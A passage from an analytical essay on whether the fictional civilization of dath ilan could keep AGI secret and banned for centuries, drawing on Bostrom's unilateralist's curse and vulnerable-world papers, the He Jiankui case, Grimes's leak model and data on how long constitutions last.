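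Scientists can reduce the risk of a bad paper coming out by randomizing their decisions. If publishing a bad paper is as harmful as suppressing a good one, a scientist with favorable evidence should publish about 15% of the time. By the essay's formulas, a bad paper then comes out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone trusts their own evidence. If the scientists want to be 70% sure before publishing, a bad paper comes out 12% of the time. With a simple majority vote, it comes out about 2% of the time.

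Bostrom and colleagues doubt that ordinary people can manage this sort of calculation. Dath ilani learn it as children, so they should suffer much less from the curse than people on Earth would. They can also use an easier argument. Anyone in dath ilan who discovers how to build AGI can guess that, among so many clever people, she isn't the first, and she should wonder why everyone who discovered it before her kept quiet.

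That argument has a weakness, because even a careful person with a strong conscience may abandon restraint if he fears that someone worse will get there first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was such a person. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction. He guessed, correctly, that others were finding the same thing, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he began to fear a German bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

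Dath ilani training also encourages dissent. People there rehearse overthrowing their government, and Keltham remembers a parable in which a city with a million happy people and a thousand miserable children holds a vote. The moral is that a large majority doesn't make something right. It's also unclear which group's opinion a dissenter should defer to. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether that group should include only the people able to act or everyone affected. Dath ilan's public never voted on AGI, so a would-be builder can say she isn't defying a majority, although no majority has endorsed her plan either.

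The standard counterexample to the principle of conformity is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them, he would presumably have kept them secret. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that applying the principle throughout history might not have made things better, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. The first paper replies that people may remember successful rebels more easily than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged dissent too much for other reasons. Both replies seem fair but inconclusive. For AGI, the better answer is that a good historical record for mavericks only shows that their mistakes, such as releasing rabbits in Australia, were survivable.

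### When everyone makes the same mistake

The 97% figure for twenty people assumes that their errors are independent. The dath ilani are too alike for that, and will tend to make the same errors. Suppose that some share of the variation in people's errors comes from a common source, and keep AGI's true value at −1:

| Share of error in common | Chance that at least one of 20 acts | Chance that the group's average estimate favors building |
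|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | almost zero |
| 50% | 65% | 8% |
| 90% | 34% | 15% |
| 100% | 16% | 16% |

Shared training makes twenty people behave more like one person. This helps prevent lone defectors, since there are fewer separate chances for somebody to go wrong, but it weakens every remedy that relies on consulting other people. In the top row, a would-be builder who asked around would almost certainly learn that she was mistaken, while in the bottom row everyone would agree with her. Bostrom and colleagues point out that majority voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent.

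A shared mistake is also harder to recover from. If one person in twenty wrongly thinks AGI is safe, the other nineteen have a reason to stop her. If everyone thinks so, Civilization builds AGI confidently and with full public support. The Keepers are supposed to guard against this, but they share even more training with one another than ordinary citizens do.

### The builder's choice

So far everyone has wanted what is best for the world. A more general potential builder weighs what she expects to gain against the risk of getting caught. Let *s* be her own estimate of the chance that her AGI would work, *G* what success is worth to her, and *D* what a disaster would cost her. Let *q* be the chance that somebody catches her before she finishes, and *C* the cost of the punishment. She should build if

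(1 − *q*) × (*sG* − (1 − *s*)*D*) − *qC* > 0.

Suppose success is worth 10, a disaster costs 10 and the punishment costs 5. A builder who is 90% sure her design will work will go ahead unless the chance of getting caught is above 62%. For a builder who is only 60% sure, the threshold is 29%. Doubling the punishment lowers these thresholds to 44% and 17%.

Now suppose she cares about everyone. Success and disaster both matter a thousand times more to her, but the punishment is the same. If she is 90% sure of her design, she will go ahead even with a 99.9% chance of getting caught. Punishment can deter ambitious people, but it has little effect on someone who sincerely believes she is saving the world, so she has to be persuaded or physically stopped.

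Of the likely motives for breaking the restraint, competence should do most to reduce overconfidence, since the dath ilani practise putting accurate odds on their beliefs. But nobody can practise aligning an AGI if the first failure is fatal, and the most overconfident person among a million may still misjudge the odds of success.

The wish to save a dying relative is a weaker motive in dath ilan than on Earth, because Civilization freezes its dead. Sincere moral dissent is much harder to remove, since people can dissent without making any mistake in reasoning.

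Civilization also still has ambitious people, such as Keltham. According to TV Tropes, he thinks Civilization undervalues selfish people like him, and he plans to prove it by getting rich, marrying about two dozen women and having 144 children. Civilization gives people like him legal ways to pursue their ambitions. It could also offer a talented person who discovered AGI a place on the secret project, which would satisfy much of that person's ambition at little risk.

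Dath ilan encourages curiosity. Its teachers lead children to rediscover the laws of gravity, and its philosophy is that you don't truly know something until you could reinvent it from scratch. This is probably a wonderful way to educate scientists, but it is alarming in a civilization hiding a dangerous discovery, because people taught this way could rediscover it. Curiosity alone might not make someone finish an AGI, but it increases the number of people who could.

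The punishment may also be mild. Everyone in dath ilan keeps the right to be frozen at death, whatever they have done, and Keltham thinks the most dangerous people deserve "preemptive cryosuspension", or being frozen early. A frozen criminal could still expect to wake up, which is humane but keeps *C* low. The main safeguard would have to be a high *q*, through surveillance or other people's willingness to report what they know.

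A builder who needs help is much easier to catch. If each person she approaches has an 80% chance of keeping quiet, a plan that needs ten of them has an 11% chance of staying secret. This protection disappears if technology improves enough that she can do the work alone.

### Keltham decides for everyone

*Planecrash* contains a long study of Keltham, a dath ilani who decides to act alone, though not with AGI. His new world, Golarion, belongs to a larger Creation run by the goddess Pharasma, who sends the dead to different afterlives. About one person in ten goes to Hell, where devils torture people for so long that some lose their names and minds and end up as paving stones.

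When Keltham learns this, he decides that Creation must not continue in its present form. In *the meeting of their minds*, he plans to release Rovagug, an imprisoned monster that wants to destroy everything, then become a god and wreck the structures that hold Creation together. The plan would kill trillions of people, including everyone he knows there. He would rather destroy only Hell, but he thinks its ruler, Asmodeus, has deliberately made that harder.

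Keltham doesn't think of this as a threat. Someone making a threat usually wants a concession and would rather not carry the threat out. Keltham prefers no Creation to the present one, though he would stop if someone ended Hell another way. He is so careful about this difference that he refuses to dull his own horror at killing everyone, because Pharasma might take dulling it as preparation for blackmail.

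His reason is that the people in Hell get "a kind of veto". He sees Creation as a trade that leaves nine people better off and one much worse off, without that person's consent. He would call off such a trade even if it harmed only one person in a hundred. His former lover Carissa, who grew up in Golarion, thinks that ceasing to exist is far worse than going to Hell. She agrees that somebody should end Hell eventually, but wants to build a better civilization first and let it find a safer way.

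Their argument is about as favorable a test of reasoning as a writer could devise. Both have superhuman intelligence and are reading each other's minds, so neither can lie or misunderstand for long. They settle several factual questions and even plan experiments together, but they still disagree because they value existence differently.

Keltham also has a ready answer to the principle of conformity. Carissa predicts that if the people of Golarion became much wiser, they would disagree widely about his plan. He gives their present opinions little weight because he suspects that generations of living under the threat of Hell have bred them not to think clearly about Hell. As he became more intelligent, he got better at explaining away everyone who disagreed with him, and he could no longer see Golarion's wrongdoers as anything but overgrown children.

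Being far from home explains much of this. Dath ilan has no Hell, and Keltham's hosts had deceived him for months about theirs. The highest authority he could have deferred to was sending people to that Hell. At home, a Keeper is supposed to help someone recover from a shock like this, but he had to recover alone. Before the crash, he had planned to prove Civilization wrong by succeeding within its rules.

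Keltham brought his values from dath ilan, though, and he insists that any dath ilani would find Golarion intolerable. According to TV Tropes, people who want to destroy the universe to end suffering are stock villains in dath ilani fiction, so his culture had warned him about the kind of person he became. He is poor evidence that an ordinary citizen would break the restraint at home, but better evidence that dath ilani cooperation depends on citizens thinking the system is legitimate. Some might stop thinking so if they learned what Civilization had hidden from them.

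Other people also suspected what he was planning. The country of Osirion had a prediction market on whether he was trying to release Rovagug. Carissa thinks his main protection was that he looked like a beginner at magic, and everyone assumed a beginner couldn't destroy the world even if he wanted to.

### He Jiankui and the people who knew

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited when they were embryos. The team had used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to try to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. Many laboratories had the skills to do this, but until then none was known to have done it.

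The norm against it was clear. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit had said that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese rules from 2003 also barred fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy.

He Jiankui said he was protecting children from HIV and its stigma, and that families needed someone willing to take the criticism. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent transmission by washing the sperm. Chinese investigators accused him of forging the ethical approval and of seeking fame and profit. He could easily have had all of these motives. He had also helped write ethical principles for such work, which a journal published that same week and later retracted.

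People he trusted knew about the project. His former doctoral adviser at Rice University, Michael Deem, took part in it. Several scientists at Stanford knew of his plans, and some urged him not to go ahead. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy months before the birth, and replied that he disapproved and would rather not be kept informed. None of them publicly raised the alarm. Peers' disapproval is evidently a much weaker safeguard than their willingness to report, and a dath ilani builder's friends might be just as reluctant to turn her in.

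In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. By then a third gene-edited child had been born. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

The punishment and the outcry seem to have discouraged imitators, at least for several years. The biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to produce gene-edited babies too, but Russian health officials called the plan premature and he didn't go ahead. The norm was weakening more openly by 2025, when the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

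The norm worked fairly well at keeping gene-edited babies rare. One determined scientist broke it, three children live with the consequences, and the rest of the world had time to respond. A ban on AGI would fail the first time someone broke it. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended creating a confidential way to report illegal or unethical gene editing, because the people who knew about the twins had none. Dath ilan's citizens can report a forbidden AGI project to the Keepers, but only if they can recognize one.

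## How much secrecy and surveillance does the restraint need?

People in dath ilan can't report a forbidden AGI project unless they know what AGI is, so keeping AGI secret makes the restraint harder to police. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks how much policing a society might need to survive its own inventions and concludes that secrecy is at best a stopgap.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do moderate harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that the urn contains at least one black ball. He treats this as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

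His main example is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make, but nobody knew that when Leo Szilard first thought of the chain reaction.

Three conditions would leave such a world exposed. First, states can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens. Second, no world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Third, many people are fairly selfish, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. With AGI, even a well-meaning builder could cause the disaster by mistake.

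Bostrom considers several milder remedies and finds that none works in general. Censorship fails if somebody else can make the same discovery, and controlling materials fails if they are as common as glass. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones buys time, but some dangers may have no good protection. He is left with two general remedies: policing good enough to stop any individual or small group, and a global authority strong enough to stop any state. Replying to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

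### Which of the three gaps can competence close?

Competence helps most with global governance. People who understand coordination failures have good reason to set up a common authority, and dath ilan had one before its leaders discovered the danger. Such an authority still needs some force in reserve in case a city refuses to cooperate, but may rarely have to use it.

Education and selection for altruism also narrow the range of people's motives. Bostrom thinks this helps surprisingly little when individuals can cause a disaster. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to cause a disaster with a new technology, so he treats one, ten, a hundred and so on as about equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people then matters only in a small part of that range, and he suggests it would cut the risk by 5% or 10%. AGI is at the dangerous end of the range because one successful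 project is enough.

Even a wise civilization would need policing to stop the people it fails to persuade. Bostrom illustrates the most extreme form of policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He estimates that watching everyone on Earth would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

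Dath ilan would have trouble building the Panopticon, which relies on AI to interpret the recordings, because dath ilan is holding back computing. With one human watcher for every hundred people, it would need ten million watchers for its billion inhabitants, before allowing for shifts. The watchers would also have to know what a forbidden AI project looks like. Civilization could tell them, which would reveal the secret to ten million more people, or it could keep them ignorant and hope they recognized such a project anyway.

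The amount of surveillance needed depends mostly on how much hardware AGI requires. If AGI takes a building full of rare chips, Civilization can watch the chip factories and leave everyone else alone. AGI would then resemble real nuclear weapons, which governments control largely by restricting uranium and plutonium. If AGI can run on a household computer, it resembles the bomb made of glass and metal, and inspectors would have to see what everyone does at home. Restricting computers can therefore protect privacy as well as delay AGI. The highest Keeper still asked for pervasive electronic surveillance, which suggests that she didn't think the hardware limits were enough.

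### Hiding a fact and everything that points to it

The surveillance also protects the secret. According to Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias*, Civilization screened off its history at great expense, and its reasons are secret too. Keltham calls this barrier the Great Screen. In *how dath ilan coordinates around solving ai alignment*, after learning that gods exist in his new world, he wonders whether dath ilan once had gods and hid them so that nobody would pray to them. He realizes this would also mean keeping the physics behind gods out of every textbook, but thinks it would take about as much effort as the screening Civilization did carry out.

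His reasoning applies to AGI even if his guess about gods is wrong. In a society of people who enjoy working things out, hiding a fact also means hiding whatever they could infer it from.

In *dark ilan*, a comic story set in Yudkowsky's fictional world of dath ilan, Ozy Brennan has a Keeper explain why hiding AGI would require hiding history. Dath ilan has self-driving cars and software that trades in prediction markets, which already suggest that a thinking machine is possible. But the public mustn't learn how quickly computers ought to improve, and people who have never seen a history of computing assume that slow progress is normal.

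Vellam, the man she is talking to, points out that this would justify hiding a century or two of history, but not whether people discovered fire before farming. She replies that AI isn't the only danger, and he asks whether engineered pandemics appeared at the same time as writing. Vellam has found a general weakness of cover stories, which is that they have to account for everything the authorities hide. If Civilization had hidden only recent history, people would know where to look, but because it hid all of history, it needs a reason that explains hiding that much.

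### The highest Keeper's suicide

The highest Keeper had to persuade 324 Representatives to accept all this without explaining why. In Bostrom's example, Szilard has the same problem. Few of his colleagues will agree to stop publishing unless he tells them what he has discovered, but telling them spreads the discovery. The Keeper chose to say nothing until Civilization had ways to contain the secret.

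She then killed herself in a way that destroyed her brain, so that nobody could ever revive her. According to the story, this shouldn't have swayed the Representatives. If leaders could win arguments by dying permanently, only people willing to do that would become leaders, which the dath ilani consider a terrible system design. Sensible Representatives would therefore ignore the death, and a sensible Keeper would expect that and not kill herself. But the Representatives did take her proposal more seriously, and they adopted it. One reader objected that the second-highest body in Governance had broken a principle that dath ilan teaches to every child.

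The objection is strong, but her death was also evidence. Suppose the Representatives initially thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was as bad as she said. Suppose also that a Keeper in her position would destroy her own brain one time in a hundred if the danger were that bad, and one time in ten thousand if it weren't. Her death should then raise their estimate to 92%. Another reader defended the Representatives in a similar way, arguing that because everyone in dath ilan is so sure that Keepers are sane, an extraordinary danger is the easier explanation for such an insane act.

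A Keeper's death becomes weaker evidence once people know that it can persuade the Representatives, because a Keeper who was sincerely mistaken about a danger might then be willing to die for her proposal too. If mistaken Keepers did this one time in two hundred, such a death would raise the Representatives' estimate to only 18%. The Representatives could reasonably be persuaded this way once, provided nobody had expected it and nobody tried it again. Even then, the Keeper's death was much better evidence that she was sincere than that she was right, and a policy meant to last for generations should have rested on more evidence than that.

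### Would nobody notice the missing chips?

An early reader of Yudkowsky's world doubted that a culture could be open and good at correcting itself while failing to notice a conspiracy against technology. In a free market, the company with the fastest computers drives the others out of business. Progress in chips stops only if every company agrees to stop, and the reader thought that people would notice that. (The reader also wondered whether the joke was that an AGI had already taken over.)

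Someone replied that most people on Earth have never heard of some world-changing ideas, such as iterated embryo selection, a proposal for raising intelligence over several generations without waiting for children to grow up, which is discussed only in small, obscure circles. They argued that if intellectuals understood that they shouldn't discuss a subject in public, even those discussions would stop. They had considered the secrecy the least realistic part of dath ilan until they thought about it this way.

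The reply explains how an idea could stay obscure, but a halt in chip progress is much easier to notice. Engineers know when a design that ought to work never reaches the factory, and their customers want faster machines. Bostrom expects trouble from people like these. He writes that if a government banned nuclear physics without saying why, the expelled students would sit around guessing at the secret. Some would guess it and tell their friends to impress them, and an opponent of the ban might publish it.

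Dath ilan could avoid some of this if its people knew that Civilization was restricting computers and accepted not knowing why. The Keepers' unexplained market bids seem to rely on that kind of acceptance. Later generations would also accept the restriction more easily because they would never have seen computers improve quickly. But the engineers working when progress stopped must have noticed, and Civilization would have had to recruit them, retire them or trust them to keep quiet.

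People would notice, as the critic says, but they might say nothing, as the reply says. Their silence would also leave mistakes uncorrected. Well-trained citizens would keep just as quiet if the restriction on chips were an error, or a way for somebody to stay in power.

### Recruiting the people who work it out

Some people will work out the secret however well others keep it. In Brennan's story, Vellam discovered AGI while working as a cheese inspector. He had ordinary intelligence by dath ilani standards but could work eighty hours a week. He had noticed that academics were quietly disappearing and that nobody ever published on certain subjects. He kept his discovery to himself for two years, then reported it because he preferred isolation in a secret laboratory to staying in his job. One in ten people at the laboratory got there by working out the secret themselves.

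This arrangement employs someone who would otherwise be likely to leak information. It also suits them, because they can't leave a puzzle alone and now get to work on a very big one.

The laboratory then has to manage a building full of people who are good at uncovering secrets. Vellam notices holes in the explanation for the hidden history and takes them to a Keeper. Keepers swear never to lie but may mislead people with true statements, so he listens for what she avoids denying and concludes that his suspicion is correct. She warns him that 84% of people regret learning a dangerous secret if their only reason was that they couldn't stand not knowing. He insists, and she makes him a Keeper.

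The second secret is that the universe is full of superintelligences that don't share human values, along with magic and intelligent cats. AGI was the *small* infohazard, which the Keepers use to test people's character. This is Brennan's joke and not part of Yudkowsky's world, but in any society with layers of secrets, people who have learned one secret can't tell whether it was the last. Even the laboratory's staff therefore can't judge whether the official policy makes sense.

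Recruitment works on Vellam because he wants to know the truth and is content to keep it from others. A person who thinks the public has a right to decide about AGI might refuse the job. Vellam tells the Keeper he would accept early freezing in exchange for an answer, and he has considered that someone might send him to the future without his consent. Freezing a dissenter until the danger has passed is gentler than killing them, but it is still imprisonment without a public trial, and the public couldn't learn what the dissenter had done.

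### Can ten million people keep a secret?

The highest Keeper wanted about a fifth of the world's smart people to work on the secret project. If "smart" means the top twentieth of a billion people, that comes to ten million.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long large groups can keep secrets. It assumes that each insider has the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak is enough. Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals, by assuming that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did:

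| Secret | People assumed to know | Years before exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM program, which spied on internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes deliberately used high estimates of how many people knew each secret. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff. These estimates make each person look more discreet than they probably were. He then used the lowest of the three rates, about 4 in a million, to test popular conspiracy theories. If NASA had faked the moon landings with the 411,000 people it employed in 1965, there would have been a 95% chance of exposure in under four years. At the same rate, at most 125 people can know a secret if its chance of exposure over a century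 must stay below 5%.

At the same rate, ten million insiders would produce about 40 leaks a year. That is the number of people multiplied by the rate. Grimes's own formula uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the yearly rate of leaks, so the rate can never exceed one, and the chance of exposure in the first year can't exceed 63%. The difference hardly matters for small groups, and with ten million insiders the secret would be out very soon by either method.

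For the chance of a leak to fall to 1% a year, each insider's annual chance of leaking would have to be about one in a billion, some 4,000 times lower than in Grimes's best case. Dath ilan would also have to maintain that rate in every generation, because new people keep joining the project.

Grimes's *Correction*, published five weeks after the original, fixed an error in how the model treats groups that change in size. The original multiplied the current rate of leaks by the total time elapsed, so the chance that a secret had *ever* come out could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. In one example, 5,000 people share a secret, their number halves every ten years, and *p* is 5 in a million. Under the original formula, the chance of exposure peaked at 12% after 14 years and then declined. The corrected formula adds up the risk from every year, and the chance rises toward 30%.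 *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) restates the model in its corrected form. The correction doesn't affect results for groups of constant size, such as the ten million.

The model may not transfer well to dath ilan. Grimes's cases all involved wrongdoing or something insiders considered wrong, and the people who exposed them acted on conscience. Most dath ilani who knew about AGI would presumably think keeping quiet was the decent thing to do. Grimes also concedes that his estimate may be too high because he took it from secrets that came out, which excludes any that were successfully kept.

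A leak might also do less damage in dath ilan. On Earth, a journalist who received secret documents would try to publish them. A dath ilani who overheard something about thinking machines would probably go to a Keeper, so the secret might not spread further. The members of the secret project also live and work under maximum security, which makes careless remarks to outsiders less likely.

Other differences make the secret harder to keep. The model leaves out outsiders who work out the truth for themselves, and dath ilan trains a billion clever people to do that. Suppose that, as in Brennan's story, one in ten of the project's members had discovered the secret alone. With ten million members who each serve fifty years, there would be 20,000 independent discoveries a year. If 99.99% of the discoverers told only the Keepers, two people a year would tell somebody else.

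Four thousand is therefore a poor estimate of how discreet the dath ilani need to be. But in the model, the size of the project matters a great deal. Bringing in a fifth of the world's best minds should speed up alignment research, but it also multiplies the number of people who could give the secret away. Civilization could limit this risk by telling most researchers only about their own part of the problem, though researchers who don't know what they are working on will find it harder to notice a fatal mistake.

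### Who checks the Keepers?

Even a perfectly kept secret could harm Civilization if the people keeping it became corrupt, a danger Keltham already sees in the Keepers' market bids.

The dath ilani have a good general rule for powers they don't trust, which is to make the power visible, give it to one person, record every use and have someone else review the record. Keltham says that elaborate committees basically never work, because nobody can see who is responsible. Someone who has served as a Delegate also can't later serve in another branch of Governance, so that nobody can win promotion by pleasing the people above them.

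The Keepers are part of these safeguards, because they protect the head of the military from politicians who might punish a refusal to crush the population. But this means that one of the most important checks on Governance depends on the Keepers' honesty. If the Keepers themselves tried to seize power, the officer whose job they protected might be their most useful ally.

The remaining check is the public's annual rehearsal for overthrowing the government. This is a strong defense against a tyrant everyone can see, because a would-be dictator knows that people who have practised rebelling are hard to intimidate. But people rebel when they think something is wrong, and a corrupt order of Keepers could make things look fine. The surveillance that protects the secret would also help the Keepers find the ringleaders of a revolt. Bostrom warns that better tools of social control can protect despots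 from rebellion.

A successful rebellion might end the restraint too. Rebels who seized the hidden base would find the world's most powerful computers and generations of research on AGI, and they might not understand why anyone had hidden them. The restraint depends more on what the public would do after a rebellion when the public is better able to remove its government. The civilization could reduce this danger by telling people in advance what is hidden and why.

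Dath ilan could also let in a few outsiders. Bostrom suggests surveillance systems that can be used only when several independent parties agree, and that show each party only what it needs. Dath ilan could do something similar by choosing a hundred citizens by lot each year to inspect the secret project and report whether the secrecy is justified. If they lived another fifty years, there would be about 5,000 current and former inspectors at any time. At Grimes's rate they would leak about once in fifty years, adding little to the risk from ten million insiders. Inspectors could still be fooled, and the Keepers might find excuses to reject awkward ones. But for Civilization as the stories describe it, the risk of leaks is a weak excuse for having no outside inspection.

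### Lasting tyranny or an open ban

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), argued that a world government would make totalitarian rule much more durable. Past totalitarian states lost wars to outside enemies, or changed course after a founding dictator died and his successors lost their zeal. Their leaders could also see that freer countries were doing better. A world government would have no outside enemies and no freer countries to compare itself with. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a worldwide totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number didn't fall.

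These are one economist's guesses about Earth, and dath ilan's voters have much better defenses than most. Still, dath ilan has two things that Caplan worried about, a single government and government influence over who has more children. He feared that a regime could use control over reproduction to breed obedient citizens. Dath ilan selects for intelligence and altruism, which sounds far better, but its officials decide who counts as altruistic.

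Matthew Barnett raised a similar worry about AI in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). As computers and algorithms improve, more people become able to build dangerous AI, so enforcing a very long pause would probably require a powerful world authority with intrusive control over computing. He thought such an authority could itself become a catastrophe. Bostrom replies to this kind of objection that a surveillance system may be safer if careful people build it in calm times than if frightened people build it in an emergency. He admits that even an unused system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government switches it on. He says his paper doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

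Defenders of an open ban think much less control would be enough. Governments would tell everyone why they were banning AGI, then police the large computing centers and the factories that supply them. Governments would have little reason to read people's letters or hide history from the public. Some campaigners on Earth add that honesty works better than officials expect, because politicians and voters can follow the argument and don't want to die either.

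An open ban also makes better use of a competent public. Citizens who know what a forbidden project looks like can report one, and researchers outside the government can point out mistakes in the official case for waiting. Bostrom's argument for strong policing applies only to acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. Hardly anyone in dath ilan has heard of AGI, so no such majority can exist there, but an open society could find out whether it has one.

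Barnett's argument is strongest against an open ban that relies on controlling hardware. If AGI needs fewer chips every year, inspectors who start with a few factories may end up searching people's homes. Dath ilan slows this expansion by holding back all computing, which an open society could also do if its voters accepted what they would lose.

Openness would also give more people the idea of building AGI. Suppose that under secrecy half of all forbidden projects go undetected, because the neighbors don't recognize them. If openness led to ten times as many projects, it would still lower the risk as long as fewer than 5% of them went undetected. Keeping the rate that low seems achievable if AGI needs a large building full of chips, but very hard if it doesn't.

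Dath ilan's leaders can put off this choice, since they can reveal the secret later but can't make it secret again once they have. That is a fair reason to keep quiet while they find out how much hardware AGI needs, but a poor one for staying quiet for generations afterwards. Governments on Earth can no longer keep the idea of AGI secret, because anyone can read about it.

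## Could the restraint last for centuries?

The highest Keeper's plan covers people who haven't been born yet, so the restraint has to hold for generations, and even small risks add up over that time. The restraint has a 13% chance of lasting 200 years if the risk of failure is 1% a year, and an 82% chance if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose the wait for safe AGI takes 200 years and any breach of the restraint kills everyone, frozen people included. Dath ilan's 97% forecast of revival can be right only if the yearly risk of a breach averages less than about 1 in 6,600.

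A constant risk, however small, eventually brings failure. The restraint can last forever only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years, the risks for all future years add up to about 0.72, and the chance of never failing is e^(−0.72), or about 49%. Most of the danger comes in the first two centuries.

| Yearly failure risk | Chance of lasting 50 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
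|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 61% | 13% | almost zero |
| Always 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 50 years | 70% | 51% | 49% |
| Starts at 0.1%, doubles every 25 years | 90% | 0.01% | almost zero |

A ban that slowly gets harder to keep can hold well for two generations and still be almost certain to fail within two centuries. Decades without a breach are also only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose people think the yearly risk of a breach is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After 75 years without one, they should consider the lower figure only about twice as likely as the higher.

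### Why the risk tends to rise

Yudkowsky expects the danger to grow unless a society takes drastic measures. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, he writes that people can't simply decide not to build it, because GPUs (the chips that AI runs on) are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading group can, and weaker and weaker groups to become able to as time passes. If all the powerful groups held back, they would only gain time, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

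Dath ilan's limits on computers restrict hardware. Software progress is harder to stop, and on Earth it has been fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 AI models on 38 standard tests into a single capability score *C* for each model. It assumes that *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the amount of computation used to train the model, *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures how good the algorithms are.

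Within a family of models that share a training recipe, *b* stays the same, so the researchers could estimate *k* from how scores rise with computation. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

That estimate is very uncertain because the value of *k* comes from only three families of Llama models, and the results ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. An older paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found a slower pace. The computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At the usual rate of progress, hardware also became 11 times as efficient over that period, and the two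 gains multiply.

Sixfold annual gains would cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7,776 in five years. If AGI took 100,000 chips when a ban began, it would then take 13. At the pace Hernandez and Brown measured, the same reduction would take about 17 years.

Both figures come from a field in which many people were looking for better algorithms. A ban would stop most of that work, but even slow progress would add up over centuries. If algorithms became 10% more efficient each year, the 7,776-fold reduction would take 94 years, and at 1% a year it would take 900. AGI presumably needs some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows whether a household computer could supply it.

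A ban meant to last for centuries therefore has to cover research and ideas as well as chips. Ideas are harder to police because inspectors can't count them as they can chips, they don't wear out, and they may come from people working on something else. A better method for scheduling deliveries or a good theory of how children learn might turn out to be a step towards AGI. Somebody would have to recognize these steps in advance and discourage them, which is roughly what the Keepers seem to be doing when they bid against computer science lessons.

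The secret project adds to the problem because people who study how to align an AGI will also learn a lot about how to build one. The longer they work, the more damage a leak or a defector could do, even if everyone outside the project obeys the rules.

### What could bring the risk down

The civilization can get better at enforcement with practice, since every forbidden project that Governance catches early reveals a gap that inspectors can close. Habit should help too. People who have never known fast computers won't miss them much, and a rule their grandparents followed may seem like common sense.

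Dath ilan's selection for altruism and intelligence could raise or lower the risk, since each generation should contain fewer reckless people but more who could build AGI on their own.

A society could also forget how to build AGI. If nobody made a fast chip for four generations, everyone who knew the practical tricks would be dead or frozen, and their successors would have to rediscover whatever the manuals left out. Dath ilan can't take full advantage of this, because its secret project needs both the computers and the theory. It also risks forgetting the reason for its restraint. A generation that has never seen a dangerous AI, and can't read its own history, has only the Keepers' word that the danger was real.

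### How long do other institutions last?

Historians have plenty of evidence about arrangements meant to last, though none about a 200-year ban on AGI. Constitutions are a reasonable comparison because founders write them to restrain ambitious people who come later.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 constitutions in independent states since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. They estimated that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a post on the blog I-CONnect, includes a passage from their later book on the risk that a constitution will end in a given year. The risk peaks at about 2.7% when a constitution is 15 years old and falls to about 2% by age 50. (These rates seem slightly too low, since at a constant 2.7% it would take 25 years for half of all constitutions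 to end.) If a ban on AGI had a 2% risk of ending each year, it would have about a 2% chance of lasting 200 years.

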